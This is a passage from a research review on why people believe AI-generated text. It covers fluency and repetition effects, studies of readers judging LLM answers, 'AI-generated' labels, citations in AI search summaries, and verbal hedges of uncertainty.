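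Researchers disagree about why repetition makes a statement seem truer. Besides fluency, Ye and colleagues discuss a theory that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Both explanations could be right.

Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, examined which stage of a decision repetition affects. They used a *diffusion model*, which treats a quick decision as a noisy build-up of evidence towards one of two limits, here "true" and "false". People may favour "true" because evidence builds up faster in that direction, or because they start closer to that limit. If the limits are 0 for "false" and a for "true", and the evidence favours neither, someone who starts at z will answer "true" with probability z/a. For example, someone who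 starts 55% of the way from "false" to "true" will answer "true" 55% of the time.

In one experiment, 75 people judged whether repeated and new statements were true, ten minutes and one week after the first reading. Repetition shortened the time they spent on things other than deciding, such as taking in the words. It also made evidence for "true" build up faster and started people closer to answering "true". These effects were weaker after a week. In another experiment, 81 people saw questions and later judged one-word answers to them. They read repeated questions faster and again leaned towards "true". Evidence built up faster only if the researchers counted reading time as part of the decision, which suggests that people start judging while they read.

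The shift in starting point is the worst of these effects for a reader's accuracy. It makes readers more likely to believe every repeated statement, true or false, without helping them tell which are true.

### Why ease is often a good guide

Trusting statements that are easy to process is often sensible. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, note that people tend to surround themselves with trustworthy company and look for reliable newspapers and websites. So a statement they have met before is more likely to be true than one they haven't, other things being equal. A fact also has only one true version and many false ones, so people should meet the true version more often than any particular false one.

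Even without repetition, people in experiments rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when they did not know whether a statement was true. Ease therefore reflects agreement with what a reader already believes. It is a much poorer guide to whether new information is true, and new information is often what people want from a chatbot.

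Clear, well-organised prose used to take time and skill to write, so readers could reasonably suppose that a writer who had taken this trouble had also checked the facts. Polish was a *costly signal*, a sign that is informative because people who lack the underlying quality find it harder to produce.

Take an invented case in which half of all writers check their facts. If 80% of the careful writers produce polished text and only 20% of the careless ones do, the chance that a polished text comes from a careful writer is

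(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose everyone gets a language model, and 95% of both groups produce polished text. The chance that a polished text comes from a writer who checked it falls to 0.5, the same as if readers ignored the prose. Anyone who still uses the old rule is 30 percentage points too confident that the writer checked. They also underrate the few remaining rough texts, giving them a 0.2 chance of coming from a careful writer when the chance is now 0.5.

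Feedback can teach people to associate faint, harder-to-read text with truth. Unkelbach (2007) had participants judge easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each one whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. When participants went on to harder statements without feedback, they judged the faint ones more likely to be true.

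In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants began with mistaken ideas about the style and readability of AI text. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, while those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better calibrated. The task was to identify the author, not to judge whether the text was true, but the results suggest that misplaced trust in polished text will last longest where people never discover their mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a battle, for example, may never learn that the answer was wrong.

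### How people judge AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge from the text alone whether an AI answer is right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated how likely each one was to be right, without seeing the model's own probability for it.

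In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table compares how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Answers that were right | AUC, model's probability | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

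The readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers. The models' own probabilities contained much more information, but the text did not convey it to the readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging answers on it.

Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were too confident. The researchers measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. For readers of GPT-3.5's answers, the average gap was about 29 percentage points.

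It is hard to tell how large this overconfidence would be in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the sample probably contained more hard questions than people usually ask. Participants could not have known that the models would get only 50–63% right, so someone who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually correct would have overestimated these answers without necessarily being overconfident in daily life. Participants' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because AUC does not depend on their overall level of confidence.

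### Length and stated confidence

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in three lengths, each with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

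Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical test favoured no effect of length.

This result doesn't show an effect of fluency, since a 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a shortcut, which fits older research on persuasion. Like polish, length used to take a writer effort, but a model can now produce it with almost none.

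Stated confidence also had a strong effect. With all three models, readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The experiment assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model really was, so the researchers used the data to simulate a system whose phrases matched the model's confidence. This system used "not sure" when the model's probability was below one threshold, "sure" when it was above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between. The researchers then kept only the cases in which a reader happened to have seen the phrase that the system would have used.

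In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the default explanations, though they were still generally less well calibrated than the models. The evidence is promising but indirect, because no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the comparison was between different groups of people.

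Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could see which answers to doubt but did not know enough to correct them. Outside the experiment, a doubtful reader could look the answer up or put off the decision.

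A prompt that controls a model's tone can also introduce errors into its answer. When asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it said the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues also conjecture about why default explanations sound so assured. A model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. Once it has written an answer, the text that fits best supports that answer, even if another answer was almost as likely. This would produce equally firm explanations for right and wrong answers, even if the model's training had not rewarded a confident tone.

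### Typing speed and layout

Chatbots often display an answer as if someone were typing it. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, 2025) tested whether the speed and order in which text appears affect what people think of it. Their 297 participants imagined they were writing fiction or working for a tourist agency, and clicked a button to have an AI tool continue a passage. The text appeared slowly (160 words a minute, a little faster than human typing), at a medium speed (600, a little faster than most people read) or almost instantly (6,000). In two other versions, it filled in backwards or in random order. The researchers paired texts with display styles at random. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

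| Rating | Slow | Medium | Fast | Backwards | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Human-like | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Display style had a large effect on comfort (partial eta squared 0.19) but little effect on perceived quality (0.02) or trustworthiness (0.03). Perceived quality was slightly but significantly higher at medium speed, although the researchers had expected no difference. Trustworthiness did not differ significantly between slow, medium and fast speeds. It fell only when the text appeared backwards or in random order, which made one participant think the tool had an error.

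Some participants did connect the speed with the content. One said that slow text creates the illusion that the computer is using more power and so giving a more accurate response. Another thought the slow texts were too detailed and the fast ones lacked depth. But participants rated the tool and its prose. They weren't asked whether they believed a particular claim, and the opening of a story can't be judged true or false.

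Much of the other research on presentation also measures outcomes other than belief. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*, found that people judged pictures prettier when higher contrast made them easier to see, and liked them more when they stayed on screen longer. The health review includes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to try it. *Easy to Understand, Easy to See* (2026) reports that fluency drives which headlines people select. Selection could still affect belief indirectly, because people who keep choosing easy headlines will see the same claims more often.

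There is little direct evidence on how bullet points and bold type, both common in chatbot answers, affect belief. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones, but they varied visual emphasis together with reasoning, evidence and tone, so the study does not show what emphasis does by itself. Bold type and bullets make a text easier to scan. Judging by the evidence on fonts and contrast, they probably make an answer more pleasant to use but not much more believable. They may matter more because they direct attention. A reader who skims may see a claim in bold and miss its qualification in plain type two lines below, much as if a summary had deleted it.

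### When the effect disappears

Repetition can make claims seem truer, but people can resist this effect if they judge whether a claim is true when they first read it. In the first experiment by Bell and colleagues, 527 people read 60 invented product claims, then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. The repeated claims seemed truer, including those that had carried a prominent "Advertising" label on first reading. In the second experiment, 519 other people did the same but also rated each claim's truth on first reading. They later gave repeated and new claims about the same ratings.

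One explanation is that people who judge a claim store their verdict with it, and later remember that verdict instead of relying on how easy the claim is to process. These memories are fragile. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the repetition effect returned after a week, even among people who had judged the claims when they first read them.

Other experiments changed how hard a task felt without changing belief. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 128 and 135 people, most of them young adults. Participants read six ambiguous headlines, three real and three fake, and wrote either two or six reasons why each might be true (or, for some people in the first experiment, false). Writing six reasons felt harder, so the theory predicts that people who wrote six reasons in favour would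 believe the headline less. But the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility in either experiment, even when a time limit gave people less chance to think. The direction of the reasons mattered much more, as people who argued for the headlines rated them 4.92 out of 9 on average, and people who argued against them 3.65. People also rated headlines that seemed familiar as more credible, as the research on repetition would predict.

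These null results are weaker evidence against fluency than they seem. The experiments varied how easily reasons came to mind, not how easily a text reads. The supposedly easy task also had a typical difficulty rating of almost 7 out of 9. The pooled comparison could usually detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations, but the repetition effect is only 0.37 and the original colour effect was 0.13. The pooled estimate of 0.08 therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

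The experiments on AI answers also show the limits of paying attention to accuracy. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were explicitly asked to judge whether each answer was right, yet they barely beat chance. Attention can stop people from mistaking familiarity for truth, but it can't supply knowledge they lack or reveal uncertainty the text doesn't express.

### How much does polish add to an AI answer?

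Smoothness alone probably makes a single claim seem only slightly truer. Repetition, the best-documented source of fluency, raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which is between five and six points on a 100-point scale if ratings typically have a standard deviation of 15 points. Readable type, which nearly every product already has, is among the weakest sources of fluency, so five points is a generous guess for the effect of polish.

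In the earlier example of 100 claims, if the reader who saw the hedges believed every claim five percentage points too firmly, their Brier score would worsen by 0.05², or 0.0025. Removing the hedges worsened a reader's score by 0.025, ten times as much. On these assumptions, a product team that has to choose between plainer formatting and keeping the word "probably" should keep the word.

The greater harm from polish is probably that it is no longer a sign of quality. Readers used to human writing may expect a confused or careless writer to produce a confused or careless page, but a fluent model can be wrong in smooth prose. This may be one reason readers in the AI experiments could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, although those experiments did not vary smoothness and so cannot confirm it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, so high confidence is justified more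 often, but that doesn't help readers find the remaining mistakes if the prose around them is just as good.

Ease of reading by itself probably has its largest effect when people read without asking whether a claim is true. Someone who asks a chatbot about the ferry they have to catch has a reason to care about accuracy, but someone who glances at three merged alerts is more like the people who only read the product claims. They may also see the alerts' claims again in that evening's headlines.

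## Do labels, citations and familiar names make AI output more believable?

Most readers cannot check for themselves whether a ferry will sail or a drug works, so often they can only judge the source. An interface can give them three cues about it. An "AI-generated" label identifies the text as machine-written, a citation points to a page that should support the claim, and the name of a known outlet suggests who is responsible for it. A designer can add or remove any of these cues without changing the wording of the claim.

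As with polished prose, a cue is useful evidence only if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. The first frequency divided by the second is the factor by which the cue should multiply the odds that a claim is true. A cue that appears beside 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones should therefore double the odds. If it appears beside 60% of both, the ratio is 1 and readers should ignore it. If it sways them anyway, they become more trusting or more doubtful but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

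### "AI-generated" on a headline

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half false. Each story had an original headline and a version that ChatGPT wrote from the article. The researchers varied which headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", and in one group they put it on some of the human-written ones.

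The label lowered the rated accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. This almost cancelled the 0.23-point advantage that ChatGPT's versions had over the originals when neither was labelled. Human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-written were also rated less accurate. The penalty was about as large for true headlines as for false ones, so the label left the 1.32-point gap between them roughly unchanged and did not help people tell them apart. In an earlier pair of experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) also found that people were more likely to call a headline inaccurate if they thought AI had written it, whether it was true or false.

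By design, AI-written headlines in these experiments were true exactly as often as human-written ones, so the best response was to ignore the label. Outside the laboratory, AI authorship could be a warning sign on a website that publishes unchecked machine text, but may not be one at a newspaper where an editor approves every line.

In another group, Altay and Gilardi labelled every false headline "False", which lowered its rated accuracy by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the AI label did. Ratings of the unlabelled true headlines did not change significantly, so the gap between ratings of true and false headlines widened to about 1.9 points. The drawback is that someone has to find out which headlines are false first.

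The second experiment tested why people rate text lower when it is labeled "AI-generated". Some participants first read a definition of the label. When the definition was that a journalist wrote the article and AI only improved its clarity, or that AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect. When the definition was that AI chose the topic and wrote everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without a definition. Readers who see "AI-generated" without a definition therefore seem to assume that no human was involved.

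The label "AI-generated" misleads readers about summaries by giving them reason to doubt the whole story. When a phone's model condenses a newspaper's alert into a notification, the reporting is still human, and the most likely error is a dropped qualifier. "Shortened by AI" would describe the risk better, though none of these experiments tested that wording.

### Lower accuracy ratings, same persuasion

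*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that labels which make people doubt a text also make its arguments less persuasive. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words on one of four little-discussed policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes salaries. GPT-4o had written the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the message came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about its author.

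On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that an AI was the author. But 31% of the people who saw no label also guessed that an AI had written the message, which weakens the comparison a little.

Both findings can hold because rating a text's accuracy and changing one's mind are different responses. Someone can doubt the author and still find a statistic about college sports revenue persuasive. The best evidence for this comes from a single experiment that measured both, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The researchers showed 3,861 British adults, a random sample of the population, an article about universal basic income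 on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered rated accuracy and interest in the policy but did not change support for it.

Even if doubting a message made it less persuasive, these experiments might miss the difference. Suppose an AI label cuts rated accuracy by 4 points from 64, and persuasion falls in proportion. The message would then lose about 6% of its 9.74-point effect, or 0.6 points, which is less than the 3-point difference Gallegos's team designed their study to detect.

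The difference in outcomes does not explain everything, because participants in the preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) also rated accuracy, and the label did not change those ratings either. They averaged 63.5 with the AI label, 64.8 with the human label and 63.9 with no label. The table compares this result with the other experiments, expressing each change as a share of the rating scale's range. It includes a comparison from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which showed people the same answers as either AI or ordinary search results.

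| Experiment | Text | Description of the author | Change in rated accuracy or trust (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first | Headline | "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" | −4.2 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | Headline | "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" | −2.4 |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | News article | "Generated by ChatGPT" | −4.1 |
| Li and Aral | Search answer | Generative AI, against ordinary search | −0.7 |
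| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy message | "Expert AI model" | −0.4 |

The last two figures could be due to chance. Judging by the standard errors in the preprint, the true effect in the Gallegos study lies between a fall of 2.7 points and a rise of 2.0, so a small penalty is possible but one of 4 points is not. The word "expert" probably accounts for part of this, since it makes the AI sound credible. The messages also contained statistics and quotations from named specialists, which gave readers something other than the author to judge, as a bare headline does not.

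All five experiments ran in 2023 and 2024, when AI text was less familiar. In the British sample, 53% had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, and the label did less harm among people who had first read a short explanation of it. The penalty may have shrunk since, but nothing in these results suggests that it has become more selective.

### Citations, including broken ones

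A citation should be more useful than a label because a reader can follow it. Li and Aral tested how citations affect readers' ratings of AI answers. In their study, 4,927 American adults each read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw them without. References raised the average rating by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, which is a small but statistically reliable gain of about 1.5% of the scale's range.

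For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also made a version in which one link was dead or opened an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was 0.02 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is stronger for dead links than for irrelevant ones, which appeared in only two answers. Because each answer kept its other references, the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link failed.

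People could notice a bad link only by trying it, and few seem to have done so. References added, on average, about six seconds and a third of a click per page. Participants whose first answer had a faulty link, when they were paying the most attention, trusted that answer no less than others did.

In one accidental case, Google's answer to the question about fighting inflation included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", which would have exposed the mistake, but adding the references still raised trust in the answer significantly.

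A clearer display might encourage people to look at sources. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared five versions of a web-searching chatbot that differed in whether and how they showed sources. In the study, 394 Americans researched a contested question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw source details in a list they had to open, in cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, in a block of cards below each answer, or in a sidebar lined up with the text.

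| Display | Hovers over sources per person |
|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 |
| Card on hover | 5.2 |
| Cards below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | 24.0 |

Permanently visible cards attracted five to seven times as many hovers, though some of these may have been the cursor crossing a card on its way elsewhere. Clicks were rare in every format, and most participants never opened a source. People who had to open the list clicked most, an average of 0.85 times each, and those with hover cards clicked least, 0.32 times, perhaps because the preview satisfied them.

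None of the four displays made the chatbot seem significantly more credible overall than showing no sources. The sidebar did make people agree more with the claim they were researching, but that result is tentative because He and Liu compared four displays on nine outcomes, and about two of those 36 comparisons would reach significance by chance. Their estimates also let each display's effect vary with the number of citations, so the sidebar's effect on agreement, taken at face value, applies to a chat with no citations, which has little relevance to the design of source displays. The experiment also didn't ask people to tell true claims from false ones, so it can't show whether a display helps them judge what is true.

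### What readers would find behind the links

Readers can't safely assume that the pages an AI summary cites support what it says. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model split these summaries into 98,020 single claims, compared each with the pages its summary cited, and found 11.0% unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, as when a summary said that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon and a source explained that it would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with one another.

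The method may explain some of this. The researchers did not examine videos or social media posts, which made up 14% of the citations. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed after Google wrote a summary but before the researchers fetched the page. The model's verdicts seem to have been accurate. Two people checked 100 of them and disagreed with only two, both of which had erred in Google's favor.

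In other ways the method was lenient. It counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, so a reader who opened only the link beside a sentence could more often find no support there. It also accepted vague support, which accounted for 4.4% of claims. One summary stated that the 2026 Oscars ceremony was scheduled to end at about 10:30 p.m., but the sources gave that end time for the previous year's ceremony, along with a typical running time. The summary presented a reasonable guess as a schedule, which is a certainty distortion, yet the method counted the claim as consistent with the source.

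A claim can be correct without support, or wrong because it faithfully summarizes a mistaken page. A reader can learn little from the mere presence of links, which has a ratio of exactly 1 because all 7,583 summaries had at least one. These include the 42% of checked summaries in which every claim was supported and the 64 in which none was.

Health summaries did better than average, with 94.8% of claims supported, but an unsupported claim matters more in health. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical AI Overviews, describes one that told a user to keep a child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The researchers could score only 12,175 of the study's 24,060 statements against a source, because the rest either had no citation or cited pages that they could not fully recover. The study's automatic checker was probably too harsh, since in 16 of its 19 disagreements with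 human coders, the humans had found support that it missed.

Biswas and Lin would call a link that nobody opens a verification signifier, though it could have been material support if someone had opened it. Pew's browsing data suggest that links usually go unopened. Citations therefore help the few readers who open them to separate true claims from false ones, but they slightly raise everyone else's belief whether or not the claim is true. Interfaces that attach evidence to each claim, discussed in a later section, are meant to make checking easier.

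### Borrowed names

Readers may trust an AI summary because it cites a familiar name, such as a respected newspaper. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the sites cited in Google's summaries had higher credibility scores, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the top three ordinary results scored higher still. But the quality of the sources was largely independent of the share of claims that were supported. A respected name is therefore evidence about the cited page, but only weak evidence that the model reported the page correctly.

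A familiar name has more force when it appears at the top. Readers give a news alert under an outlet's logo the trust that the outlet has earned by checking its stories. If the phone's software has rewritten the alert, as Apple's did with the BBC's, the outlet has not checked the new wording. The logo still makes the alert more believable, although the outlet did not choose the software and cannot correct its output. Forgers exploit the same effect on purpose, and *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) notes that disinformation often cites reputable sources to seem more believable.

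When a phone rewrites a news outlet's alerts, readers can end up trusting the alerts too much or the outlet too little. Suppose 99 in 100 of the outlet's alerts are right, but the phone introduces a mistake into 5 in every 100, so about 94 are right. Readers who still expect 99 in 100 to be right are overconfident by five points. If readers instead notice the mistakes and blame the outlet, whose name they see, its apparent error rate rises from 1% to 6%, although its journalists have done nothing differently. Those readers will then also doubt the outlet's own website, where 99 stories in 100 are still right.

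An early AI label may protect an institution's credibility but make its message less believable. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages written by AI. When people were told this at the start, they found the messages less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution that issued the messages kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the institution fell substantially. When nobody mentioned AI, readers did not suspect it. An institution can choose when to disclose its own use of AI, but when a phone rewrites a newspaper's alerts, the newspaper depends on the phone's maker to disclose it.

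It remains uncertain how much a logo adds to belief in an AI-written alert. Altay and Gilardi removed the sources from their headlines, and Gallegos's team also removed institutional names, so neither experiment tested a trusted name against an AI label. A name with a good record helps readers choose between outlets, provided the outlet wrote the words. It can't help them choose among one outlet's alerts, because the accurate and garbled ones carry the same logo.

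## Does putting uncertainty into words help readers believe the right amount?

A hedge can help readers tell which claims deserve belief because it applies to a single claim, whereas a logo or an "AI-generated" label applies to everything under it. Many communicators still leave hedges out because they expect to lose their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that journalists regularly ignore scientific uncertainty and doctors hesitate to discuss it with patients. It also quotes a US National Academies report warning that people may blame uncertainty on poor science. If hedging does reduce trust, a chatbot that hedges honestly may lose its users to one that doesn't.

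### Ranges, statements and the word "estimated"

Van der Bles's team tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the live BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third saw the figure with a statement that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number was, how much they trusted it, and how trustworthy the people who produced it were.

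The table pools the four online experiments and shows how far each kind of wording moved the ratings, in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone.

| Rating | Explicit statement | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as an explicit statement or as a range. The statement lowered trust in the number a good deal, while the range lowered it only slightly. Trust in the source fell little in either case. These effects did not depend on people's politics. Opponents of immigration trusted a migration figure less than supporters did, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

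Milder wording, such as "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make figures seem detectably more uncertain to readers. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Only the range made the figure seem significantly more uncertain (3.56 out of 7, against 3.31 for the bare figure), and neither "estimated" nor the range changed trust. These readers had volunteered for the survey and already rated the statisticians highly, so a more hostile audience might respond differently. Still, adding "estimated" to every figure probably doesn't make readers see the figures as less certain.

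Readers should trust a number less the more uncertain it is, but the evidence on this is less encouraging. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". Readers noticed that the number was uncertain, but neither change significantly affected how uncertain they thought it was.

### A range that readers may have skipped

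Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and an explicit statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range did not change it significantly.

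In a second experiment, 2,309 British adults read the average number of daily Covid deaths, either for the past week or as a forecast for the next. This time, adding a range did not significantly lower trust in the number, but it also didn't make the number seem more uncertain. People who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated its uncertainty at 3.94 out of 7, and people who saw only the 591 rated it at 3.99.

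Kerr and colleagues conclude that communicators can use ranges without seriously damaging their credibility. That is sound advice about trust. But a forecast that could be off by nearly a factor of two should leave readers less sure than a single figure does, and here it did not. Perhaps many readers skipped the brackets, or took a precise-looking range as a sign of careful work. Neither team asked readers what values they thought plausible, which would have shown whether they had taken in the range.

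### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot often answers with a name or a date, which it can't give as a range, so it usually has to express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how many people would rely on an AI answer, depending on the phrase that introduces it. The table shows some of the results.

| Phrase | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
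| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is not. Taken literally, someone who is "not 100% sure" might be 95% sure, yet almost nobody would rely on that answer. All the weakest phrases contain the word "maybe", which may be part of the reason. Chat models use these phrases often. In the same paper's counts of their output, "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times.

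In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in fuller answers by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Readers may have taken "it's not clear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge rather than on the engine's answer.

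*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) mistakenly cites Kim's experiment as evidence that hedging reduced confidence and acceptance "without improving accuracy". The gain in accuracy is one of the experiment's main findings. The description better fits an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the paper also discusses. Zhang's participants saw an AI's confidence scores and sensibly accepted its low-confidence advice less often, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

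The two results are compatible. Doubting an answer improves a decision only if the reader has a better alternative. This limit also applied to participants in the Steyvers experiments, even when the wording matched the model's confidence.

Experience with an AI can also outweigh its wording. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but that the accuracy they had seen from it had a stronger effect on whether they took its advice. Confident wording should therefore have the most influence on people who rarely find out whether the AI's answers were right.

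### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

Poelitz's team also ran an experiment that separates the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right places. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, who can't see the AI's board, tells the AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. The researchers showed the recorded moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each one. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

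Each participant saw one of five versions of the AI's messages. Some versions added a precise description of the piece, and two of those also added hedges. In one of these two, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they added a hedge whenever the model's reported beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough to indicate doubt. The last column shows the share of sound decisions (right moves accepted and wrong moves not accepted), calculated from the acceptance rates and assuming 36% of the moves are right.

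| What people saw | Accepted right moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) | Sound decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79 | 78 | 43 |
| With description | 79 | 57 | 56 |
| With description, hedges on wrong moves | 74 | 36 | 67 |
| With description, hedges from the model's own doubt | 60 | 50 | 54 |
| Original message, board visible | 65 | 30 | 68 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Accurately placed hedges helped them almost as much as seeing the board did. Hedges based on the model's own doubt made people reject many more right moves and only slightly more wrong ones, so overall they did no better than with the description alone.

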